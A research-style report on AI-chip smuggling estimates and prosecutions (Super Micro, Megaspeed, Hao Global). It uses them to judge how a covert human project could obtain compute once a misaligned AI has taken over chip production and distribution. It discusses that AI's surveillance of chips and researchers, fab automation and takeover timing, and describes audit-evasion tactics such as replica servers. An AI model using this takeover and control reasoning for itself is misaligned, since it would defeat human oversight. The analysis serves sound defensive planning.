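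The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch took its ranges for vendors and sales largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the size of a typical vendor, all three are wrong in the same direction.

CNAS made one rough check of its own by searching three Chinese online marketplaces. It found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

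Much less smuggling shows up in official records. For its report *Covert Compute*, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement documents and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain fewer than 500 chips. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so its totals are minimums.

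### A guilty plea in Texas

Operation Gatekeeper is the smallest of the three best-documented cases and has the strongest proof. The Department of Justice's December 2025 announcement, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, describes a scheme run from inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million of the funding came by wire transfer from China.

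Prosecutors also charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, over the scheme. The complaint against Gong alleges that intermediaries bought chips while claiming they were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports need no licence. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly relabelled the chips with the name of a company that did not exist. These were still allegations when the Department of Justice made its announcement.

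The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, and detained at least one shipment while the scheme was still running. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from Hao Global as having reached China, a figure from the plea deal. At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy more than 5,000 chips, so the rest either never arrived or were left out of what Hsu admitted.

### Super Micro and the replica servers

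The Super Micro case is more than ten times larger. In March 2026, the Department of Justice announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the American server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

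Prosecutors allege that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025, and that false documents listed it as the final user. The servers often went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the front company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China this way in about three weeks in April and May 2025.

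Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The only specific figure the indictment gives for servers sent to China is $510 million, but it alleges that "most" of the servers went there, so Epoch assumed a total between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The $510 million of servers, delivered in less than a month, would alone be about 29,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times what a covert project would need to train its own model.

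As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang had the holds removed, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the front company had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. For an audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. It allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December, but this time surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

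Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

Taiwan brought its own case in August, indicting nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid server exports to China. They reportedly included a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

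### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, quickly became one of Southeast Asia's largest buyers of Nvidia hardware. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 chips for at least $4.6 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 were mostly Blackwells, so they would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s.

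Missing chips are weaker evidence of smuggling than a documented shipment, because some could have been in storage or in transit. Epoch's model allows that none of them went to China. But other findings have added to the suspicion. Indonesian police found empty server racks when they raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in early 2026, after the FBI asked for help tracing chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). C4ADS found that the company has a complicated ownership structure and that some of its owners have possible ties to China.

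Officials in the region have been slow to establish what happened. In April 2025, Malaysian police opened an inquiry into the transit of diverted chips, according to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026). In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry was still working with customs to find out whether chips imported by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local unit, had been re-exported, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

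On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. A superseding indictment, announced in the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, to the case against Liaw and Chang. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly helped pay for servers and coordinate their shipment to China. He is also accused of using his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Shao is a fugitive, and the claims against him are unproved.

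Epoch's estimate treated the two cases as separate. If some of the 50,000 missing chips are in the servers that prosecutors link to Megaspeed in the new charge, Epoch counted those chips twice.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had answered questions about Megaspeed at the Senate hearing five days earlier. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Under questioning, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

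More cases have followed these three. In October, the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. In November, a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips each, a common number for AI servers, they would have held about 7,300 chips.

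### What made it possible

Smugglers found many willing sellers. Controlled chips can fetch one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price in China, which leaves enough money to pay everyone along the route. Some sellers allegedly knew about the smuggling, as in the Super Micro case, but others may not have checked their buyers carefully. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure had raised no serious concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a customer, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026).

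The United States spent little on enforcement relative to the size of the smuggling trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, had a total budget of $191 million in 2025. It spent $55 million a year on enforcing export controls, while CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. The bureau's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms even as it took on the new chip rules and wider sanctions on Russia.

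Smuggling was hard to spot because the legal trade was so large. Even 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be only about 3 percent of all those sold by the end of 2025, and Southeast Asia was building data centres so fast that an order for thousands of servers did not look unusual. CNAS modelled two main kinds of front: shell companies that bought fairly small numbers of chips from resellers, and real cloud companies that bought large numbers directly from manufacturers and passed some of them on. A working cloud company is harder to expose because much of its business can be legitimate.

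Smuggling also depended on a safe destination. Chinese law does not forbid reselling chips that the United States controls, so vendors could advertise and buyers could shop around. According to Epoch AI, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 from him at a time. A broker who called himself William arranged a single order of 2,400 chips for $120 million, large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia.

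William's order alone was more than twice the 1,000 H100-equivalents that a covert project would need to adapt an existing model for a narrow purpose. But while William could look for customers fairly openly, the project would have to deal with a few trusted suppliers, more like the Chinese users who arrange their own imports instead of buying on the market. Epoch put these private imports at about 18 percent of the total, but this was a judgement, because journalists have little way of seeing them.

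### Found out too late

In the two largest cases, the chips were probably already gone by the time the authorities acted. The Super Micro servers allegedly reached China in April and May 2025. The company's auditors inspected the replicas in August, and prosecutors announced charges the following March. If the buyers had installed the $510 million worth of servers promptly, they would have had about ten months of use before the charges became public. At 40 percent utilisation, 29,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, three times the upper bound on the training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

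For the same reason, the high detection rates in Epoch's model are less discouraging for a smuggler than they sound. An investigator who catches a broker may uncover two years of past deliveries without recovering any chips. The US could prosecute the people it caught, but it could not send officers into a Chinese data centre to collect the hardware, so late discovery did little harm to the Chinese buyers. A covert project would not have this protection if the adversary could reach its chips. A shipping record found a year later could still lead to them, and the project would be safe only if it had finished using the chips or moved them somewhere the record did not show.

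## Would smuggling still work if the adversary ran production and distribution?

Smuggling mostly wouldn't work. In 2024 and 2025, one set of companies made the chips, others sold and shipped them, and a small agency checked a few of them afterwards. Smugglers took advantage of the divisions between these groups. An adversary with supply control makes, sells, ships and inspects the chips itself, and it can keep a single set of records for all four jobs.

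Forbidden chips would still sell for high prices, and might sell for even more than they do now. But today's sellers earn money from an order even when the chips end up in the wrong country, so they have little reason to investigate the buyer. The adversary would have little use for the revenue and a strong incentive to check where the chips were going.

Smugglers would lose most of the cover that a large legal trade provides, because the adversary would see every order and could compare it with the buyer's floor space, electricity contract and earlier purchases.

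Smugglers also benefited because their smuggling was discovered late, but an adversary that counted its stock every day could notice a missing server within days. The covert project would lack the safe destination that smugglers had in China.

Even if the adversary ran production and distribution, chips would still be small and people would still handle them. A thousand H100s fit in 125 servers, at eight per server, and some of the people who build, move and repair those servers might want to help smugglers.

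### A treaty with the roles reversed

The closest research to this situation is on how to enforce an AI treaty. There, the enforcer is a legitimate inspectorate and the people hiding chips are the danger. Here the adversary is the enforcer, but the physical problem of hiding chips is much the same.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under supervision. They divide the enforcer's work into three sub-problems:

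- making sure that new chips go only to supervised sites, which they call preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared, or detecting hidden capacity
- stopping the owners of supervised chips from misusing them, or preventing escape from the control regime

A covert project could intercept new chips, hide old ones, or secretly use machines that the adversary already supervises, and it needs only one of these routes to work. For each route, Koopmanschap and Barten look for a breaking point, the cluster size below which the adversary's methods stop working. They expect secret use to stay difficult at any size, because inspectors can watch each chip, rerun declared work to check the results, and, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole building. That would close the rental route that Chinese companies use to get around export controls.

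*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes enforcement in more detail. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or linked together, would have to keep them at a declared site open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them to such sites. They would also keep a register of each cluster's location and chip types, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving any AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

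The limit of 16 is low because Scher and colleagues wanted illegal training to be impractically slow. By their estimate, 16 H100s running 8-bit training at 50 percent utilisation would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A project that kept every site within the limit would need 63 sites for 1,000 chips and 625 for 10,000. The draft also forbids linking small stocks or rotating them between sites to avoid monitoring.

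Monitoring of new chips starts in the fab and continues through HBM production, testing, packaging and server assembly. A plant that the coalition can't monitor has to stop making AI chips. If smuggling continued anyway, Scher and colleagues say, the coalition could ban new AI chips altogether.

Koopmanschap and Barten also list detecting illegal chip trade among the draft's measures. An adversary could go further and run sting operations, offering chips for sale to see who wanted them. Stings would hurt the project even if it never responded to one, because it could no longer trust any seller it didn't already know.

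### Why new chips are easy to follow

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking new chips stays feasible even if a dangerous cluster comes to need very few chips. The enforcer follows each chip from the fab onwards, so the records show a gap whether ten chips or ten thousand go missing.

They concede that stealing enough chips in transit gets easier as the number needed falls. The effect depends on what fraction of its output the adversary can lose before the project has enough chips. Suppose the adversary's plants make 10 million H100-equivalents a year. Losing one in a thousand would give the project the 10,000 it needs to train its own model, and losing one in ten thousand would give it the 1,000 it needs to adapt an existing one. To prevent this, the adversary would have to do 30 to 300 times better than US export controls, which let through about 3 percent by Epoch AI's median estimate.

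That standard is hard to meet, but it is easier for chips than for nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors have to weigh and sample powders and liquids, and small measuring errors add up, whereas a machine can count and identify individual chips.

### Where chips could still go missing

The accounts are weakest where they depend on someone's judgement of a chip's condition. In a fab, those judgements determine the reported yield. If sixty H100-sized chips fit on a wafer and forty of them work, making 10 million working chips takes 250,000 wafers and leaves 5 million rejects. Overstating the reject rate by one percentage point would hide 150,000 working chips. Some rejects are also partly usable, because manufacturers can often switch off a faulty section and sell the rest.

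An outside auditor would struggle to find an error of that size, because yields vary. But the adversary would have the test results for every chip on every wafer, and a sudden run of failures on one machine or shift would stand out. A bare processor is also not much use without HBM and advanced packaging, whose suppliers keep their own records. To hide a finished chip, somebody would have to falsify the processor count, the memory stack count and the packaging plant's count, and make all three agree.

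Repair is probably a better opening, since the chips are already complete. Data centres constantly replace faulty parts, and a technician's report may be the only evidence that a part is beyond repair. If one chip in a hundred went back for repair each year, a stock of 20 million would produce 200,000 returns a year, far more than the project needs. The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses this by counting a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and by banning the salvage of parts without permission. An adversary with the same rule would want every dead chip returned.

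Theft during transport is harder to disguise. The adversary would notice as soon as a shipment failed to arrive, and it would know the serial number of everything in it. The search would begin at once, but the thieves would need to use the chips undetected for months or years to get much out of them. Chips that the adversary believes it has destroyed would therefore be far more useful to the project than chips it knows are missing.

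These openings might yield tens or hundreds of chips, and perhaps a few thousand over several years if a loyal insider stayed in place. These figures are guesses, because nobody has measured loss rates under surveillance this close. Reaching 10,000 chips this way would mean repeating the same fraud many times against an opponent that keeps all the records.

### Registries and location checks

A registry lists where each chip ought to be. Governments and companies are now working on ways to check where it really is. In the simplest method, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

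*maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

A reply that arrives after one millisecond shows that the chip is within 100 kilometres. Slow equipment along the way can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can seem nearer only if a closer device replies in its place.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but often not enough to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The checks also can't show who is using a chip, and well-resourced adversaries might be able to fake a location.

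The technology is in use on a small scale. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, about 1 percent of the roughly 10 million that Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. According to Voltgrid News, the tool relies on signed reports that work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it cannot cover most H100s and older chips.

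The US Chip Security Act would make such a mechanism compulsory for advanced chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, Congress moved to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on China (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed all three on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his endorsement as the last approval the plan needed. The act was not yet law on 8 December (Digital Journal, *US Congress eyes tightened chip controls after Nvidia scandal*, 2026), but the defence bill has passed every year for more than half a century.

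The act's March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic" audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that owners can prepare for an audit they know is coming. The alleged replica servers in the Super Micro case are an example.

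The Semiconductor Industry Association has questioned whether tracking is practical, calling the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, and Foster has an interest in saying tracking is feasible.

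Most of these obstacles come from separate parties who don't trust one another. Chipmakers object to the cost, owners object to being watched, and the Commerce Department must ask both for information. An adversary that ran the chipmaker could build the checks into every new chip and refuse to supply anyone who disabled them. Physics would still limit what the checks could do, and older chips already in use would lack them. A chip that must report its location before it will work is also close to one its maker can disable remotely.

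### Why hidden chips are harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that enforcement fails first at finding chips that are already hidden. Searchers have to work out which of the world's buildings contain chips, whereas trackers start with a known chip and try to find out where it went. Smaller clusters are harder to find because they look more like everything else.

Their argument is mostly about cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled machines as hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to classify satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below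 that size.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses have loads of about 0.1 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an inspectorate could still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was hiding them, but couldn't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Scher and colleagues similarly guess that clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy to find and that clusters below 100 are difficult, while it is unclear how hard clusters of 1,000 would be. Neither estimate is firm. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study by Clymer, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment is under-investigated. They also assume that each chip draws one kilowatt, so a site of 10,000 would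 draw 10 megawatts. At the 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip that Teague and colleagues use, a site would reach 10 megawatts with only 5,000 to 6,700 chips.

This is less encouraging for the project than it sounds, because treaty designers are asking whether an inspectorate can be confident that it has found everything, while the project's operators need to know whether their own site will survive. If a search found nine out of ten hidden clusters, the treaty would have failed, but so would most covert projects.

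The adversary would also be able to give each building more attention than a human agency could. Small sites are hard to find partly because there are so many buildings to check and people's attention is limited. A thousand H100s can run more than 20,000 copies of a model like R1, roughly one for every data centre above 0.1 megawatts. Each copy could spend months on one building's permits, deliveries and electricity use if the adversary had those records. Under supply control it may not have them, and it would still need somebody to inspect the building.

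The adversary might do better to look for people than for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, few enough for governments to interview. An adversary could watch the same group for unexplained career changes or moves. If everyone who knew how to use the smuggled chips disappeared in the same month, the adversary could detect the project even if the chips were well hidden.

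### Does the adversary need people to make chips?

All of this assumes the adversary's control over production is close to complete. The main reason to doubt that is the "silicon leash" argument. Fabs run on the tacit knowledge of thousands of people, skills they learned on the job and never wrote down. An AI that depends on those people has to keep them working and cooperative, and any of them might leak information or divert chips.

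EUV took a long joint effort to develop, and ASML relies on thousands of suppliers, which supports the first half of this claim. An AI that took over such a network by force could easily stop it from working.

The second half of the argument is weaker. An engineer who keeps a lithography machine running is very hard to replace but never handles a finished chip. Far fewer people test, pack, store, ship and repair the finished product, and much of their work is easier to automate. The adversary could therefore keep relying on people to make chips while removing most of them from the places where chips could be smuggled out.

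It would also be hard to recruit the people who remained. Those who didn't know that a misaligned AI ran their company would have no reason to help the project, and the adversary would have good reason to watch those who did. Each approach to a potential helper is also a risk. If each person approached has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports is 43 percent (0.9⁸) after eight approaches and 12 percent after twenty. The insiders charged in the Super Micro case were allegedly senior enough to have holds on shipments removed. Under supply control, nobody that senior would be outside the adversary's influence.

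The opposing view, raised in the discussion under Steven Byrnes's essay *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), is that an AI could run on existing chips while it automates the rest of the economy, so it wouldn't matter if the fabs stopped for a while. This is plausible because a tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run about 50 million copies of a model the size of R1, more workers than most countries have. It is less clear whether they could learn to run a fab. They could read every manual and simulate every process, but manuals leave out tacit knowledge, and experiments on real wafers take weeks. They would also need robots to do the physical work. The adversary would have only as long as its chips lasted, which Scher and colleagues estimate at a few years for a typical AI chip.

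So the dispute depends on whether an AI could automate chipmaking before its existing hardware wore out, which nobody knows. AI systems have recently made fast progress in mathematics and software, where they can test an idea in seconds, but that is weak evidence of how quickly they would progress in work on physical machines.

If the adversary still depends on human staff, it has to keep them running the plants for years, perhaps decades. The plants keep making new chips, and a few might be smuggled out. The staff also have some power over the adversary because they could slow or stop work. They might help the covert project more by passing on information, such as how many chips the adversary is adding or which records it checks, than by supplying hardware.

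If the AI can run on existing chips, it can shut the fabrication plants until it has machines to operate them. The project would then have no new chips to divert and would have to compete with the AI for those that already exist. But the AI would stop growing for a time, so a project with a fixed number of chips would fall behind more slowly.

In his essay, Byrnes expects a future kind of AI to need far less computing power than today's models. If he is right, both the adversary and a rival could manage with very few chips. Sixteen H100s might be enough, and none of the searches that Koopmanschap and Barten describe could reliably find so few. But the project would have to discover the new method itself, with fewer researchers and no help from an adversary that already had it.

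### How much control, and how soon?

If the adversary controlled only production, smuggling would work much as it does now, because the adversary would be unable to track most chips after they left the plant. A project with money and a believable front company could probably buy 1,000 H100-equivalents, and perhaps 10,000. The adversary's main defence would be to sell fewer chips, which would raise the price for everyone and make large orders more conspicuous.

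An adversary that controlled production and distribution would prevent most smuggling. The project might still get small numbers of chips diverted from repair and scrap, or a legitimate owner might let it use chips already delivered. Getting a thousand new chips would be a major achievement, and 10,000 would probably be more than it could get. Even if a theft succeeded, an adversary with full control might later find or disable the chips.

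Moving from one degree to the next takes time. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days just to find and consolidate existing clusters. They rely on an earlier estimate that secure on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready in months. They think retrofitting existing chips could take one to two years if someone were already tracking them. An AI might shorten the design work, but it would still have to manufacture and install new chips or get access to the old ones.

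The project's best chance to buy chips is therefore before the adversary finishes building this system, and ideally before it has any reason to look for the project. That period may be shorter than the estimates suggest. If governments and chipmakers build registries and location checks to stop smuggling to China, an AI that later took over those institutions could use them right away.

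## How many existing chips could be gathered, and how long would they last?

An adversary that tracked every new chip would still have to deal with the millions that other people bought before it took over. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total AI computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Sales up to mid-2025 came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, so the total a year later was probably a little over 30 million. A covert project that wanted 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 1/3,000 of that total.

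Most of these chips are fairly new. In Epoch AI's quarterly sales table, chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8 percent of the total at the end of 2025.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, at around 5 million H100-equivalents. Almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

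Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to a company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to other customers.

These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than chips. The five companies' 71 percent comes to 14.3 million H100-equivalents, and adding about 850,000 for the cloud company CoreWeave and 550,000 for xAI gives 15.7 million. The Chinese figure is also consistent with H100-equivalents. Epoch's quarterly table lists about 3 million chips for Chinese customers by late 2025, but half of them were weak H20s, and together they had the computing power of only 1.1 million H100s. The two units are easy to confuse because the table's entries add up to similar world totals, about 20.7 million chips and 18 million H100-equivalents.

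"Traced" chips were attributed to companies by estimate, not followed individually. Nvidia reports roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers, financial analysts estimate how that share divides among them, and Epoch AI checks the result against the companies' capital spending. If 5,000 chips vanished from a Microsoft warehouse, Epoch's estimate would not change. An adversary with the order books of Nvidia and the server makers could trace chips far more accurately, because it would have names, dates and serial numbers.

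Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only about 15 percent of the stock, although Epoch built it from public sources and wasn't looking for small sites.

The 3.36 million H100-equivalents with other owners are mostly Nvidia chips. Epoch thinks the majority may belong to smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens. Many of those companies run national projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", which brought in 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. This category should also include the chips smuggled to China, because Epoch's figure for China leaves them out. At Epoch's median estimate of 660,000, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the category.

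Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The project could gather far fewer, because a chip that investigators can't trace still has an owner, who is probably using it.

### Outside the large data centres

The project would have the best chance of getting chips from small owners, such as universities, hospitals, engineering firms, resellers and start-ups with a few servers. Nobody has counted these owners' chips, but there are two crude ways to guess the total.

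Subtracting the smuggled chips and Tesla's from the 3.36 million leaves about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. If a tenth of those are at small sites, small sites hold 260,000. Alternatively, 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. If one in ten of them has that many, they hold 100,000 to 300,000 in total. Both one-in-ten figures are guesses, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence. Still, a few hundred thousand seems more likely than a few thousand or several million.

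Delta, a university supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, has 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) and 608 H100s, or about 750 H100-equivalents. Reaching 10,000 would take more than thirteen such machines. Hundreds of researchers typically share a machine like this, and they would notice if part of it disappeared. A company with two idle servers is less likely to attract attention, but the project would need more than sixty such companies to reach 1,000.

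Additional chips are in warehouses and half-finished data centres. Chips usually take one or two quarters to go from sale to operation, so Epoch estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other 4 to 8 million were with server makers, in transit, or waiting to be installed. CoreWeave alone had bought about 70,000 that it had not yet deployed. Nvidia held another $21 billion of inventory, which Epoch's total excludes.

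No user would notice if a chip that isn't running yet went missing, but its owner has paid tens of thousands of dollars for it and will keep track of it. Most of these idle chips also belong to the companies that the adversary would control first. The chips would help the project mainly in the first weeks after a takeover, while the adversary was still working out what hardware it had.

The second-hand market is smaller than the stock of chips suggests. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 note from Princeton's technology-policy centre, points out that a used H100 is useless without power, cooling, networking and people who can run it. The companies that have these are largely the ones that would be selling. The note also cites the fall in H100 rental prices, from a peak of over $8 an hour to about $2.10, as evidence that old chips were losing value. Rental prices then rose about 30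 percent in the first months of 2026, which gave owners a reason to keep old chips running. Used chips would become easier to find if new chips were plentiful and owners wanted to free up electricity to run them.

### Gaming cards

Gaming graphics cards can also train and run AI models. Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of gaming cards a year, mostly to individuals, and no government keeps a list of the buyers.

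Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, has about a sixth of an H100's speed in 16-bit training. The table compares the 4090 with three AI chips, using Epoch's conversion rates for the AI chips.

| Chip | Number that match 10,000 H100s | Rated power of the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 60,000 | 27 MW |
| A100 | 31,700 | 12.7 MW |
| H100 | 10,000 | 7 MW |
| B200 | 4,000 | 4.7 MW |

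Cooling and other equipment roughly double the power figures for the AI chips. Sixty thousand gaming cards in one place would therefore be much easier to find than the H100s they replaced.

Memory is a bigger problem than processing speed. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, against 80 for an H100, so a model that needs 20 H100s to train would need 67 gaming cards. Those cards would have to exchange data constantly, and their connections are slow. Inside a server, an H100 can send about 450 gigabytes a second to other H100s over Nvidia's dedicated links. The RTX 4090 lacks those links and must use the computer's ordinary expansion slot, which carries about 32 gigabytes a second.

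Running a finished model is much easier. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters, such as one of those distilled from DeepSeek-R1, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single card. Cards in different buildings could each run their own copy with hardly any communication between them. The same cards could generate attempts for reinforcement learning if the model was small enough.

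Six thousand gaming cards have the arithmetic speed of about 1,000 H100s, so they could be used to adapt a small open model for a narrow purpose, but they would be poorly suited to training a large model from scratch. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this limitation to ease somewhat as training methods need less communication between cards, which is one reason they think enforcement will get harder. The adversary could stop production of new gaming cards because they come from the same few advanced plants, but it would have trouble collecting the old ones from people's homes.

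### How often chips fail

The most widely quoted failure rates come from the 419 interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty chips and another 72 to their high-bandwidth memory. A yearly rate follows from

*failures per chip per year = failures ÷ chips × 365 ÷ days*

The 148 chip faults give 6.1 percent a year, and including the memory faults gives 9.1 percent.

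But these figures count interruptions, and an interruption doesn't always mean that a chip has died. One faulty chip can stop a run that spans thousands, and many faults disappear after a restart or a driver reset. Memory faults are often repairable, because an H100 has spare rows of memory that can replace damaged ones. According to *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, a compilation of published studies, Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days.

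The compilation is about data centres in orbit, where nobody can replace a broken chip. A covert project cut off from new supplies would be in much the same position. The compilation's central estimate is that 4 percent of chips fail permanently each year, within a range of 2.5 to 6 percent, but no study it cites measured that rate directly. The estimate also relies partly on Meta's three interventions, which may understate permanent failures. Automatic systems can keep a training run going by moving the work to a spare server, but somebody may still have to replace the faulty chip later.

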